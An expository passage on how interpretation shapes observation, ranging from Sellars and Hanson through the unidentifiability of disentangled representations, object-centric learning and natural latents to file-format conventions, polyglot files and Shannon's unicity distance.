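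Gibson's followers can accept all this and still deny that perceivers infer anything. A spirit level is accurate only where gravity is the main force on the bubble, but it does not reason from a premise about gravity. Perhaps the visual system is likewise built for a world of mostly rigid things without representing that they are rigid. This is a reasonable view of what happens in the brain, and the experiments described above do not refute it, since a Bayesian model may predict people's answers without matching the steps by which they reach them. But the ambiguity remains whether the brain represents the assumption of rigidity or merely depends on it, and percepts are reliable only where that assumption holds.

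### Whether any observation comes without interpretation

Philosophers have often hoped to justify beliefs about objects by tracing them back to something that involves no interpretation, such as a bare experience of colour. Two writers of the 1950s argued that no such starting point exists. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), the philosopher of science Norwood Russell Hanson imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Tycho, who believes that the sun goes round the Earth, sees the sun rise, while Kepler, who believes that the Earth turns, sees the horizon roll away from the sun. Hanson argued that seeing and interpreting are a single step here, because neither man is aware of first seeing a neutral bright disc and then interpreting it.

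The evidence from vision partly supports Hanson. Even how grey a patch looks depends on how the observer reads the shape of the scene, and nobody experiences the luminance of 40 first. But the assumptions that shape perception are mostly not theories like Tycho's or Kepler's. Michotte's observers knew the figure had a gap, but it still looked like a whole triangle. Tycho and Kepler presumably share the assumption about overhead light and the preference for rigid objects, so they can agree that the gap between disc and horizon is growing. Their agreement gives astronomy shared observations, although these already contain a good deal of interpretation.

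Wilfrid Sellars attacked the idea of a neutral starting point on other grounds in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), calling it the "Myth of the Given". He argued that an experience can justify a belief only if it bears on whether the belief is true, so it must present things as being a certain way. But taking things to be a certain way requires concepts, which people have to learn along with a great deal else. An experience without such content might cause a belief but could not be a reason for it.

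Sellars's example is a salesman, John, whose tie shop has just installed electric light. John calls a tie green, and a friend takes him outside, where it is blue. John learns to say that such a tie "looks green" in the shop. He can make this report only because he already knows what it is for a tie to be green and which lighting is normal for judging colours. So although "looks green" sounds safer and more basic than "is green", it still depends on an assumption about lighting.

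A *foundationalist*, someone who holds that some beliefs are justified without support from others, can answer that Sellars confuses two kinds of dependence. John needed training to acquire the concept "green", but it does not follow that he needs a separate argument that the light is normal whenever he sees a green tie. James Pryor, who defended a view of this kind in 2000, holds that if a person seems to perceive a bump in front of them, they thereby have some justification for believing it is there, unless they have a reason to doubt it. Such beliefs can then serve as starting points even though they are fallible and depend on concepts.

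Roger White raised a difficulty for Pryor's view in 2006 that uses only elementary probability. Let E be the experience of a bump, and let S be the possibility that the person has this experience while the thing is really a dent. Since S includes E,

p(S | E) = p(S) / p(E),

which is never smaller than p(S). Suppose that before looking the person gave E a probability of 0.5 and S a probability of 0.1. After the experience, S has a probability of 0.2, and the person should be 80% sure of a bump. Having the experience has made the deceptive case *more* probable. The final 80% cannot exceed the 90% confidence that the person already had that S was false. So experience can make someone confident about the bump only if they were at least as confident beforehand that their eyes would not mislead them in this way, and that earlier confidence looks very much like the prior on lighting.

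The foundationalist can accept the arithmetic and still deny that the earlier confidence needs its own evidence. Perhaps people may reasonably trust their eyes at first, and give up that trust in a particular case when something goes wrong. The observers whom Adams and colleagues trained did something similar when they touched what looked like a bump and felt a dent. Sellars could reply that changing one's responses after an error is not the same as having a reason for them, since the infants who saw one rod also responded usefully but could not have given or understood a reason. The two sides disagree about what justification requires, and more experiments on vision are unlikely to settle that.

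## Whether a machine can learn objects from pixels alone

People see objects with the help of assumptions about light, motion and rigidity. Researchers have proved that a machine without such assumptions cannot, in general, learn that the world contains cups and tables from the statistics of pixel brightness, even with millions of images. They have also identified several assumptions that would make this possible.

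### The ugly duckling theorem

To group pixels into objects, or objects into kinds, a program has to treat some things as more alike than others. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe showed that counting shared properties can't determine which things are more alike if every property counts equally, because any two different things share as many properties as any other two.

Let a predicate be anything that picks out a set of things. Among n things there are 2ⁿ sets, and so 2ⁿ predicates. If a predicate is true of two given things, its set must include both, and may include or leave out each of the other n − 2. Any two things therefore share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates.

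Take two swans, A and B, and a duckling, C, and write each predicate as the set of animals it is true of. The swans share two predicates, {A, B} and {A, B, C}. Swan A and the duckling also share two, {A, C} and {A, B, C}, and swan B and the duckling share {B, C} and {A, B, C}. Measured by the number of shared predicates, the duckling is as similar to each swan as the swans are to each other.

Logic alone can't show that {A, B}, the set of white birds, is a real property and {B, C} an artificial one. Suppose that A and C are on the left of the pond. Then {B, C} contains the birds that have exactly one of the properties "white" and "on the left", which sounds artificial. But someone who started with "white" and this odd predicate could define "on the left" as having exactly one of those two properties. Neither vocabulary has priority in logic, just as no relation did in Newman's objection to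 Russell.

The theorem no longer applies once some predicates count for more than others. If "white" counts three times, the swans score 4 together, while each swan scores 2 with the duckling. People and animals clearly do weight properties, and they benefit from expecting a second tiger to behave like the first. But the weights have to be added to the list of birds and sets. Similarly, any set of pixels in an image is a candidate object until something favours some sets over others.

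### Factors that no image can separate

Statistics might seem able to supply the weights. Suppose a set of images shows a disc that varies in position and brightness. These two are *latent variables*, or factors, which generate the images but do not appear in them directly. Researchers call a representation *disentangled* if changing one factor changes only one number in it. If position and brightness vary independently, a program could perhaps find them without labels by looking for independent quantities that together account for the pixels.

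A short calculation shows what goes wrong. Let z₁ be the position and z₂ the brightness, each measured from its average. Suppose that they are independent and that each has a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A renderer g turns each pair into an image g(z₁, z₂). Now define

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Both have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which for Gaussian variables mixed in this way means that they are independent. So u and v have exactly the same joint distribution as z₁ and z₂. Since z₁ = (u + v)/√2 and z₂ = (u − v)/√2, a second renderer

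h(u, v) = g((u + v)/√2, (u − v)/√2)

produces the same images with the same probabilities. Yet u and v are thoroughly entangled with the original factors. Moving the disc from (z₁, z₂) = (1, 1) to (2, 1), with its brightness unchanged, takes (u, v) from (1.41, 0) to (2.12, 0.71). A program that reports u and v has made no mistake about any pixel, and more images will not correct it.

The bell curve makes this example easy, but the problem is more general. A program can separate independent factors if the data are weighted sums of them and at most one factor is Gaussian. But images are not weighted sums of position and brightness, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is not enough to separate the factors when the mixing may be nonlinear. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a version of this result for disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised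 Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one functions leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new factor depend on every old one. One way to build such a function is to convert each factor to a Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotate the results as above, and convert them back.

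They also tested six then-popular methods. Each used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers (ten, in this study) and rebuilds the image from them. Each method added a penalty to discourage dependence among the numbers or to limit how much information they carried. They trained each method with six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points on seven sets of simple images whose true factors were known, producing more than 12,000 models.

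On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. The researchers found no reliable way to tell a good run from a bad one without labels. Settings that had done best on one set of images by one measure did at least as well as a random choice only 54.9% of the time when both the images and the measure were redrawn. The researchers also did not find that disentangled representations reduced the number of examples needed for later learning. These results come from 2018 methods tested on toy images, and better methods could change them. But the theorem still applies to any method that only rewards independence, because u and v are just as independent as position and brightness.

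### Assumptions that restore identifiability

The theorem does not rule out learning the factors with a further assumption. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a method can learn them only if it favours some solutions over others and the images come from a world in which the favoured solutions are right.

One such assumption uses an *auxiliary variable*, something observed along with each image, such as the day it was taken. The factors must be independent of each other on any given day, and their distributions must differ from day to day. If both factors have variance 1 on Monday and the variance of position rises to 4 on Tuesday, then Tuesday's covariance of u and v is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. The mixed pair is no longer independent, so the program can reject it. Two days are enough to rule out rotations like this one, but not every nonlinear mixture. Khemakhem and colleagues gave a general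 condition in 2020. For d Gaussian factors and a smooth one-to-one renderer, 2d + 1 days suffice if the days differ enough. Each day has a list of 2d numbers, made up of μ/σ² and 1/σ² for each factor, where μ is the factor's mean that day and σ² its variance. The differences between the first day's list and the other 2d lists must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the rest.

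Change over time can also help distinguish the true factors from mixtures of them. Klindt and colleagues (2021) assumed that between one video frame and the next, each factor changes independently by an amount Δ with probability density proportional to exp(−λ|Δ|^α), where λ is a positive constant and α is less than 2. Such changes are usually tiny and occasionally large, so one factor often changes while the others hardly do. With α = 1, if the disc moves by one unit and keeps its brightness, the sum of |Δ| is 1 in the true factors but 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 in the mixed ones, so the mixed factors do not follow the assumed distribution. With α = 2, which gives Gaussian changes, the sum of squares is 1 either way and the ambiguity returns. Klindt and colleagues found that objects in natural videos do tend to change in this way, but they measured this in videos that had already been divided into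 objects, so their evidence depends on someone having already identified the objects.

An experimenter can also intervene. Suppose that for every value of each factor, the program receives a batch of images in which the experimenter holds that factor at that value while the others vary freely. Suppose also that the program must find one number in its representation that stays constant within every batch for that factor. That number cannot depend on the other factors, since they vary within the batches, so it depends only on the chosen factor. The mixed pair, u and v, fails this test because both numbers vary when the position is fixed and the brightness is not. The assumption is strong, since the experimenter must be able to act on single factors before the program has learned what they are.

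None of these assumptions is about objects. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) instead makes assumptions about how objects produce pixels, and allows the factors to depend on one another in any way. This suits real scenes, where a coffee cup makes a table more likely even though the cup isn't part of the table. The paper describes a scene by K *slots*, each a list of M numbers for the properties of one object, and makes two assumptions about the renderer f.

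*Compositionality* means that, in any given scene, no pixel depends on more than one slot. Let I_k(z) be the set of pixels that change when slot k changes slightly in scene z, meaning the pixels n for which ∂f_n/∂z_k is not zero. Compositionality requires that I_j(z) and I_k(z) share no pixels for every scene z and every two different slots j and k.

*Irreducibility* means that an object does not fall apart into independent pieces. Divide the pixels of one object into any two parts, S and T. Then

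rank J(S ∪ T) < rank J(S) + rank J(T),

where J(S) is the table of derivatives that records how each pixel in S responds to each latent number. Its rank counts the independent ways in which those pixels can change. For example, let a cup have two properties, position and brightness. The left half of the cup responds to both, so its rank is 2, and so is the rank of the right half. The whole cup also has rank 2, which is less than 2 + 2, so the halves belong together. If one slot instead held the brightness of two separate lamps, each lamp would have rank 1 and the pair rank 2 = 1 + 1. The slot would contain two objects.

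Suppose f is smooth and one-to-one with a smooth inverse, and every combination of latent values can occur. Suppose also that the program's encoding is smooth and invertible in the same sense, uses the same total number of latent numbers, and is compositional when run backwards to make images. Brady and colleagues proved that each of the program's slots then describes exactly one true object, up to the order of the slots and a reversible rewriting of the numbers inside them. Roughly, this is because a slot that rendered the left halves of a cup and a plate, each with two properties, would need to hold four independent numbers but has room for only two. If other slots held some of those numbers, some pixels would depend on several slots, which compositionality forbids.

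These assumptions resemble those that infants seem to use. When the two ends of a rod move together behind a block, their positions are linked, so they count as dependent parts of one thing. But photographs often break the rule about pixels. Light from a window pane comes from both the glass and the room behind it, and the pixels along an object's edge can depend on what the object partly hides. Brady and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data and on images of simple coloured shapes. Models that rebuilt the images well and kept their slots separate were generally better at recovering the true objects, which supports the theory for scenes that nearly meet its assumptions.

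### Objects in photographs

*Object-centric learning* is the branch of machine learning that tries to build such representations, usually by training a network with slots to rebuild images or features of images. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, compared three slot methods with two segmentation models, which learn to outline objects by training on images whose objects are already outlined. The test scenes were computer-generated from scans of real objects, with 3 to 10 objects in each Movi-C scene and 11 to 23 in each Movi-E scene. The scores below measure how well the best-fitting outline matches each true object, where 100 is a perfect match.

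| Model | Type | Movi-C | Movi-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | Slots | 43.6 | 26.4 |
| Dinosaur | Slots | 34.5 | 24.2 |
| FT-Dinosaur | Slots | 44.2 | 29.9 |
| HQES | Segmentation | 65.4 | 63.8 |
| SAM | Segmentation | 73.5 | 69.7 |

FT-Dinosaur had trained on scenes of the same kind, while the segmentation models had not. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that researchers can largely stop working on how to separate objects and should study what separated objects are useful for. That is sensible engineering advice, but the result does not show that pixels are enough, because HQES learned from about 151,000 images with outlines that reflected people's decisions about what counts as an object.

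According to *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026), nobody has yet managed, without such outlines, to train a model on natural images to learn both how to divide a picture into objects and how to represent each object. Models that try to learn both from scratch divide pictures in ways that do not match the objects. Models that divide pictures well rely on another network already trained on millions of images.

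Even with outlines to learn from, a program cannot always tell which object a person means. If a car has two properties, its position and the angle of its door, then pixels on the door respond to both and have rank 2, while pixels on the rest of the car respond only to position and have rank 1. The whole car has rank 2, which is less than the sum of its parts' ranks, so the door and the rest of the car are dependent parts of one object under Brady and colleagues' definition. But someone who clicks on the door handle may want an outline of the handle, the door or the whole car, and all three contain the pixel they clicked.

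Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), released in 2023, handles this ambiguity by proposing three outlines for a single click, typically a whole, a part and a smaller part, and estimating the quality of each. If it produced only one outline, it would tend to blend the possibilities into a shape that matches none of them. Training therefore counts only the error of the best outline. A further click can show which one the user wants.

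The third version accepts short phrases as well as clicks. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) call the new task "intrinsically ambiguous", since "mouse" can mean an animal or a device and people disagree about whether a mirror includes its frame. They asked three experts to outline objects in the test images and changed the scoring to accept more than one valid interpretation. The model still produces three candidate outlines for every object it tracks through a video, and keeps the one it is most confident in. Its training data include 52 million outlines for 4 million different phrases. This labelling, done by people and machines, makes the program very good at guessing what people usually mean, but a single click on a car door could still mean the door or the whole car.

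### Natural latents

So far the extra assumptions have come from the designer or from people's labels. Some researchers think that the structure of the world itself would lead very different minds to the same high-level variables, a view called the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which part of this hypothesis would hold.

They imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. A variable Λ is a *natural latent* over X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

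- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to determine Λ.

Temperature is the standard example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, measuring any one large chunk of the gas gives the temperature very precisely. Once someone knows the temperature, the detailed motions in that chunk give almost no further information about those in another, well-separated chunk.

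The main theorem is that any mediating variable determines every redundant variable. The exact version has a short proof. Let M mediate between X₁ and X₂, and let R be redundant, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Once M is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and therefore so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Both equal R, so R is independent of itself given M. This is possible only if R is constant once M is known, so M determines R.

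If Alice uses a natural latent and Bob uses any variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂, Alice's variable can be worked out from Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, since each trivially mediates between the two. Alice can therefore be sure that her variable is a function of his only if it is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

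The results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. The two results almost always agree unless the bias is very close to a half. On average, knowing the second batch of flips leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

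This answers the ugly duckling theorem only in part, because the natural latent depends on how the world is divided into X₁ and X₂, and Alice and Bob must agree on that division. Suppose that X₁ is the positions of all the particles in an ideal gas and X₂ is their velocities. The positions give no information about temperature, so redundancy fails and temperature is not a natural latent over this division. Dividing the gas into regions of space seems much more reasonable, but the theorem about natural latents takes the division as given. Also, an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be read off from each part alone and the parts have nothing else in common. The mathematics cannot settle whether chairs or persons come close to meeting these conditions, because that depends on what the world is like.

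### Whether different networks converge

If the world favours certain variables, networks that learn separately should end up with similar representations. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which says that they do, and that models approach a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. They tested this on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image and caption pair, they found the ten images that a vision model represented as most similar to its image and the ten captions that a language model represented as most similar to its caption, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. Language models that were better at predicting text had more overlap with vision models, although they had learned from text alone. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence from this and later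 studies "overwhelming", but finds no agreement about what the models converge to.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with larger collections of items. The two lists shared 13.5% of their entries when the collection had 1,024 items, against about 1% by chance, but only 0.8% when it had 15 million. In a small collection, both models may have the same nearest neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a larger one, the vision model's nearest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Agreement held steady when the lists grew in proportion to the collection, so the models share broad categories. Longer captions increased agreement, but the gains stopped at around 100 to 250 words.

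The measure is also in dispute. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score as more similar merely because they are larger. After they corrected for this, most of the evidence for global similarity disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction's handling of the best-matching layers can cause this disappearance, so global convergence remains an open question. They add that an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger collection, which explains at least part of the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found. This is a fair point about what the test measures, but two vision models, or two language models, still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections, so models can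 pass the finer comparison when they learn from the same kind of data.

Where networks do agree, the cause may be the architecture their designers chose. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and found that untrained ones, with random settings, were more alike than trained ones, which means much of the similarity must come from their shared architecture. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, by one measure, the type of architecture predicted similarity better than the training data or the organisation that trained the model. A second measure did not separate the types, and the study leaves the question open. Shared architecture is a weaker explanation for agreement between images and captions, since a random network has no way to connect a photograph of a dog with the word "dog".

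Shared data could explain that agreement. People took the photographs, chose what to put in them and wrote the captions, so both kinds of data already reflect human categories. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models might converge on a shared statistical model of what generates their data, but objects to inferring from this that there is a single underlying reality. Koepke and colleagues found roughly the pattern one would expect of natural latents, with the photograph as X₁ and the caption as X₂. Either one is usually enough to tell that there is a car, while only the photograph shows its exact pose. But the word "car" is in the caption because a person wrote it. A better test would compare networks that learned through different senses from data that nobody had selected or described.

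## What makes a pattern of charge on a disk a file

Networks that outline cars in photographs depend on the judgments of many people, most of whom never wrote down a rule for what counts as an object. Computer storage is a simpler case because engineers chose nearly every rule for reading electric charge as a letter or a picture, and documented most of them. We can name the convention at each step and say where it is found.

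### From charge to light

Suppose a laptop holds a file called greeting.txt, which contains the word "Hi". The laptop's disk is probably a solid-state drive, in which each memory cell is a transistor that traps electrons. The trapped charge changes the voltage at which the transistor conducts. The drive's controller, a small built-in computer, applies a test voltage and checks whether current flows. In the simplest drives, the controller reads a cell as 1 if it conducts and 0 if it doesn't, though the opposite convention would work just as well.

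| Step | Convention | Where it resides |
|---|---|---|
| Charge to bits | Voltage thresholds, and a code for correcting errors | The controller's circuits and built-in software |
| Bits to bytes | Groups of eight, in a fixed order | The wiring of the controller and the processor |
| Bytes to numbered blocks | A map from block numbers to groups of cells | The drive's own cells, in a layout known to the controller |
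| Blocks to a named file | A directory that lists names, lengths and block numbers | The directory is on the disk, and the rules for reading it are in the operating system |
| File to text | A character code or other file format | The program that opens the file, and a published standard |
| File name to icon | A table that links endings such as ".txt" to programs and pictures | The operating system's settings, also on the disk |
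| Text to shapes | A font | Another file on the disk |
| Shapes to light | A scale from numbers to brightness | The graphics chip and the screen's electronics |
| Light to a greeting | English spelling and usage | The brains of people who read English |

Even the location of the file depends on a convention. The controller moves data around to keep cells from wearing out early, so block 7 may occupy different cells tomorrow. A block often holds 4,096 bytes, and "Hi" needs only two. The other 4,094 may still contain part of an older file, and only the length recorded in the directory excludes them from the new one.

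Several of these conventions are themselves files on the same disk, so something has to interpret them too. This chain of interpretation ends at the processor's circuits. When the laptop starts, its processor runs a small program from a separate chip, and the way its transistors are connected determines how it responds to each instruction. Nothing has to interpret those connections for the current to flow. This explains how the machine gets started, but not why anyone should count what it does as the *correct* reading of the charge.

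### Two bytes with several readings

The two bytes in greeting.txt are 48 and 69 in hexadecimal, or base 16, which are 72 and 105 in ordinary numbers. In ASCII, the character code that most text files build on, 72 is "H" and 105 is "i". A program that expects one whole number instead computes

72 × 256 + 105 = 18,537

if it takes the first byte as the more significant, and

105 × 256 + 72 = 26,952

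if it takes the second. Internet protocols use the first order and most personal computers use the second. In the character code of IBM's American mainframes, the same bytes spell "çÑ". In an image they could be two dark grey dots, and to the processor in most PCs they are the start of a multiplication instruction.

Plain text files often carry no label identifying their character encoding, so programs sometimes guess it. When a file contained only "Bush hid the facts", older versions of Windows Notepad wrongly read each pair of bytes as one character and displayed nine Chinese characters.

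Some formats do include such a label. A TIFF image begins with "II" if its numbers put the less significant byte first and "MM" if they put it last. Because the two letters are the same, a program reads them correctly in either order. But the label is useful only to a program that already treats the file as a TIFF, since "MM" in a text file is just two letters.

### Files that are valid in two formats

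Longer files usually leave less room for choice, because most formats have internal rules that arbitrary bytes would break. People can nevertheless build a file that obeys two sets of rules. Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Where the Polyglots Are*, studied these *polyglot* files, which are valid in two or more formats. They use a classification by Ange Albertini, who wrote a program for making such files:

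- *Stack*: one file follows the other.
- *Parasite*: one file sits inside the comments of the other, which programs for that format skip.
- *Zipper*: each file sits inside the other's comments.
- *Cavity*: one file fills padding that the other leaves unused.

If someone attaches a ZIP archive to the end of a JPEG photograph, an image viewer and an archive program can each read a complete file from the result. The viewer starts at the front and stops at the marker that ends the picture, while the archive program looks for the archive's index at the back.

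Koch and colleagues describe a fraud that another researcher, Popescu, showed to be possible. An attacker sends someone a PDF that requests a bank transfer. The victim opens it, sees the right amount and adds a digital signature, which would become invalid if the contents changed. But the file is also a TIFF image of the same request with a much larger amount. The attacker changes only the ending of the file's name, which is not part of the contents, and sends the file to the bank. The bank's computer opens it as a TIFF, and the signature is still valid.

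Software often misses a polyglot's second format. Koch and colleagues tested five existing tools and scored them by F1, which combines the share of a tool's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds. No tool scored above 93.32% at telling polyglots from ordinary files, or above 83.74% at naming every format in a file. A neural network they trained for the purpose scored 99.20% and 99.47% on these two tasks. They generated the polyglots with their own program, which imitates polyglots used in real attacks, so the network might do worse on polyglots built differently.

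Both formats are present, and the evidence for each is as strong as it would be in an ordinary file, so these errors are not cases of underdetermination.

### Recovering a file without its directory

When a user deletes a file, the operating system usually marks its directory entry and blocks as free. The bytes stay in place until something overwrites them, though a solid-state drive may erase them soon after the deletion to make room. A recovery program can search for what remains without using the directory by looking for signatures, the fixed bytes with which files in many formats begin.

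Longer signatures are more reliable. A one-terabyte disk contains about 244 million blocks of 4,096 bytes. If the disk held only random bytes, about 15 of those blocks would start with FF D8 FF, the three bytes that begin a JPEG photograph. The PNG image format has an eight-byte signature, and the probability of a false match anywhere on the same disk would be about one in 75 billion. Real disks produce more false matches, partly because documents contain embedded pictures.

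After a program finds the start of a photograph, it must still find the rest, which the operating system may have scattered. If the photograph fills ten blocks and the program knows which is first, the other nine can follow in 362,880 orders. The program can test an order by decoding it and checking for sudden breaks in the picture. This test uses a prior about what photographs look like in place of the missing directory. The program may recover the whole picture this way, but not the file's name if only the directory recorded it.

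### When the data exclude nothing

A photograph can be recovered after its directory is lost because most arrangements of its blocks make no sense as pictures. The one-time pad, a method of encryption, eliminates this advantage. The sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds a letter of the key to each letter of the message, and subtracts 26 from any sum above 25.

| Message | Key | Sum | Ciphertext |
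|---|---|---|---|
| CAT (2, 0, 19) | VYG (21, 24, 6) | 23, 24, 25 | XYZ |
| DOG (3, 14, 6) | UKT (20, 10, 19) | 23, 24, 25 | XYZ |

There are 26³ = 17,576 strings of three letters, and for each of them exactly one key produces XYZ. If the sender picks the key at random and uses it only once, every message has the same probability, 1/17,576, of becoming XYZ. Bayes' rule then gives

p(CAT | XYZ) = p(CAT) × (1/17,576) ÷ (1/17,576) = p(CAT).

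In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon defined *perfect secrecy* to mean that seeing the ciphertext should not change how likely an eavesdropper thinks each message is. An eavesdropper who thought CAT ten times as likely as DOG beforehand should still think so afterwards. Shannon proved that this requires at least as many keys as possible messages. The eavesdropper still learns the message's length and that someone sent a message. Shannon suggested hiding the fact that a message was sent by encrypting a "blank" whenever there was nothing to send.

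Suppose the sender stores XYZ on one disk and VYG on another. Each disk alone holds three random letters, but together they give CAT. Saying that one disk contains the message and the other only the key would be arbitrary, because both play the same part in the calculation.

### How much text settles the reading

When the key is shorter than the message, a long enough text can rule out wrong readings. Shannon showed this with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places and so has only 26 keys. He opened a book at random and took a passage that began in the middle of the word "increases". After three letters, four readings had a substantial probability. After four letters, two were left: the wrong one, PERN, at 63%, and the right one, CREA, at 37%. After five letters, only CREAS was left.

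For larger ciphers, Shannon measured the key and the language separately. H(K) is the uncertainty about the key, which is the logarithm of the number of keys if all are equally likely. D is the *redundancy* of the language, or how much its patterns reduce the information each letter carries. A letter chosen at random from 26 carries log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. A letter of ordinary English carries about 1.5 bits on average, because the earlier letters make some continuations much more likely than others, so D is about 3.2 bits per letter.

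Only a fraction 2^(−DN) of all strings of N letters are sensible English. If decoding with a wrong key gives a more or less random string, the expected number of wrong keys that yield sensible English is about

2^H(K) × 2^(−DN) = 2^(H(K) − DN).

This falls to one when N reaches

U = H(K)/D,

which Shannon called the *unicity distance*. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter always stands for the same other letter. There are 26! ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ keys, so H(K) is 88.4 bits, and U = 88.4/3.2 ≈ 28 letters. The change is abrupt. With 20 letters of ciphertext, the formula predicts about 22 million wrong keys that give sensible text. With 40 letters, it predicts about one in a trillion.

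Shannon reported that 30 letters nearly always had a unique solution in practice, while it was usually easy to find several for 20. But the close agreement with 28 is partly luck. Shannon took D as 0.7 decimal digits (2.3 bits) a letter and the key size as about 20 digits, which gave roughly 30 letters. Diffie (2015), in *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, points out that the key size should be about 27 digits. With this correction, Shannon's value of D gives 38 letters, which is too many.

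Shannon's more careful estimate of 27 letters takes into account that a short message does not use the whole key. Twenty-seven letters of English typically include about 14 different ones, and keys that differ only in the unused letters give the same text. The part of the key that matters then has 26 × 25 × … × 13 ≈ 8.4 × 10¹⁷ possibilities, or about 60 bits. Dividing by a redundancy of 2.3 bits per letter gives about 26 letters. The simple calculation overstates both the effective key size and the redundancy in so short a passage, and the two errors nearly cancel.

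The method depends on redundancy. If the sender first compresses the message so well that every string of bits expands into sensible English, the redundancy D is zero and no amount of ciphertext will determine the key.

### Knowing the language and the kind of cipher

Unicity distance is an identifiability result that assumes the analyst knows the language and the class of ciphers. The ciphers that a California murderer who called himself the Zodiac sent to newspapers tested the second assumption. In 1969, Donald and Bettye Harden solved the first, which had 408 characters, eight days after he mailed it. It was a substitution cipher with several symbols for some letters. The second had 340 characters and looked similar, but took 51 years to solve. Oranchak, Blake and Van Eycke (2024), in *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher*, describe how they found that he had also rearranged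 the letters.

The cipher was longer than its unicity distance. If each of its 63 different symbols could stand for any of 26 letters, the key would be 63 × 4.7 ≈ 296 bits and the unicity distance about 93 letters. But substitution alone could not produce the correct reading, so more computing power would not have helped a search limited to substitutions.

People claimed solutions anyway, including the writer Robert Graysmith, whose 1986 solution depended on rearranging letters freely. The FBI judged that "the solution has been forced". Each such free choice works like extra key, so more text is needed to confirm the result. A later Zodiac cipher of 13 characters is supposed to give the killer's name. People have proposed many thousands of solutions to it, and Oranchak and colleagues note that most cannot be tested scientifically. Shannon advised trusting a solution if the text is considerably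 longer than the unicity distance, and otherwise suspecting that the analyst has read it into the ciphertext.

Shannon suggested that analysts who do not know the type of cipher treat the type as part of the key. If there are 1,000 equally likely types with keys of the same size, this adds about 10 bits to the key, so the analyst needs about three more letters of enciphered English. This works only for a limited list of types. An analyst who allows every possible rule must include the one-time pad, and then no length of text is enough unless some rules start out less probable than others, as under a simplicity prior.

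Shannon also remarked that if a message between Martian invaders were intercepted, any prior probabilities for their language would be too uncertain to mean much. In ordinary cases, he thought only extreme errors in the prior would matter, because the formula depends on logarithms. Misjudging a probability by a factor of 1,000 again changes the result by only about 10 bits.

The same reasoning explains why people seldom notice ambiguity on their own disks. Choosing among 4,000 known file formats takes 12 bits, and the signature of a PNG image alone supplies 64. The two bytes 48 69 supply far too little, so a reader has to rely on a directory entry, a file name or a guess.

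### Whether raw footage is knowledge

Even when everyone agrees on how to read a file, it may be unclear whether the file amounts to knowledge. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) asks what it would mean, in purely physical terms, for knowledge to build up in one region of a closed system, such as a shipping container full of animals, plants and computers. Flint hopes for a definition that would let people determine what a machine-learning system knows without relying on the system's own answers.

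An obvious candidate is *mutual information*, which measures how much learning the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y).

Suppose someone hides a ring in one of eight drawers, each equally likely, while a camera records it. Viewing the recording removes all log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty about the drawer, so the recording and the ring's location have 3 bits of mutual information. But nearly everything has mutual information with its surroundings. Light that bounces off people and strikes a rock in orbit leaves tiny traces in the rock, and Flint objects that by this measure the rock has learned an enormous amount about human affairs.

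One fix is to count only states such as a computer's zeros and ones, which let someone predict the machine's next state without knowing the position of every electron. This excludes the traces in the rock. It also implies that a computer that merely records everything knows more than a person who forgets most of what they saw but can build models and act on them. Processing a recording cannot increase its mutual information with the scene. If a detective watches the footage and writes "drawer 5", the note has the same 3 bits about the ring and far less information about everything else, but people would find the note more useful.

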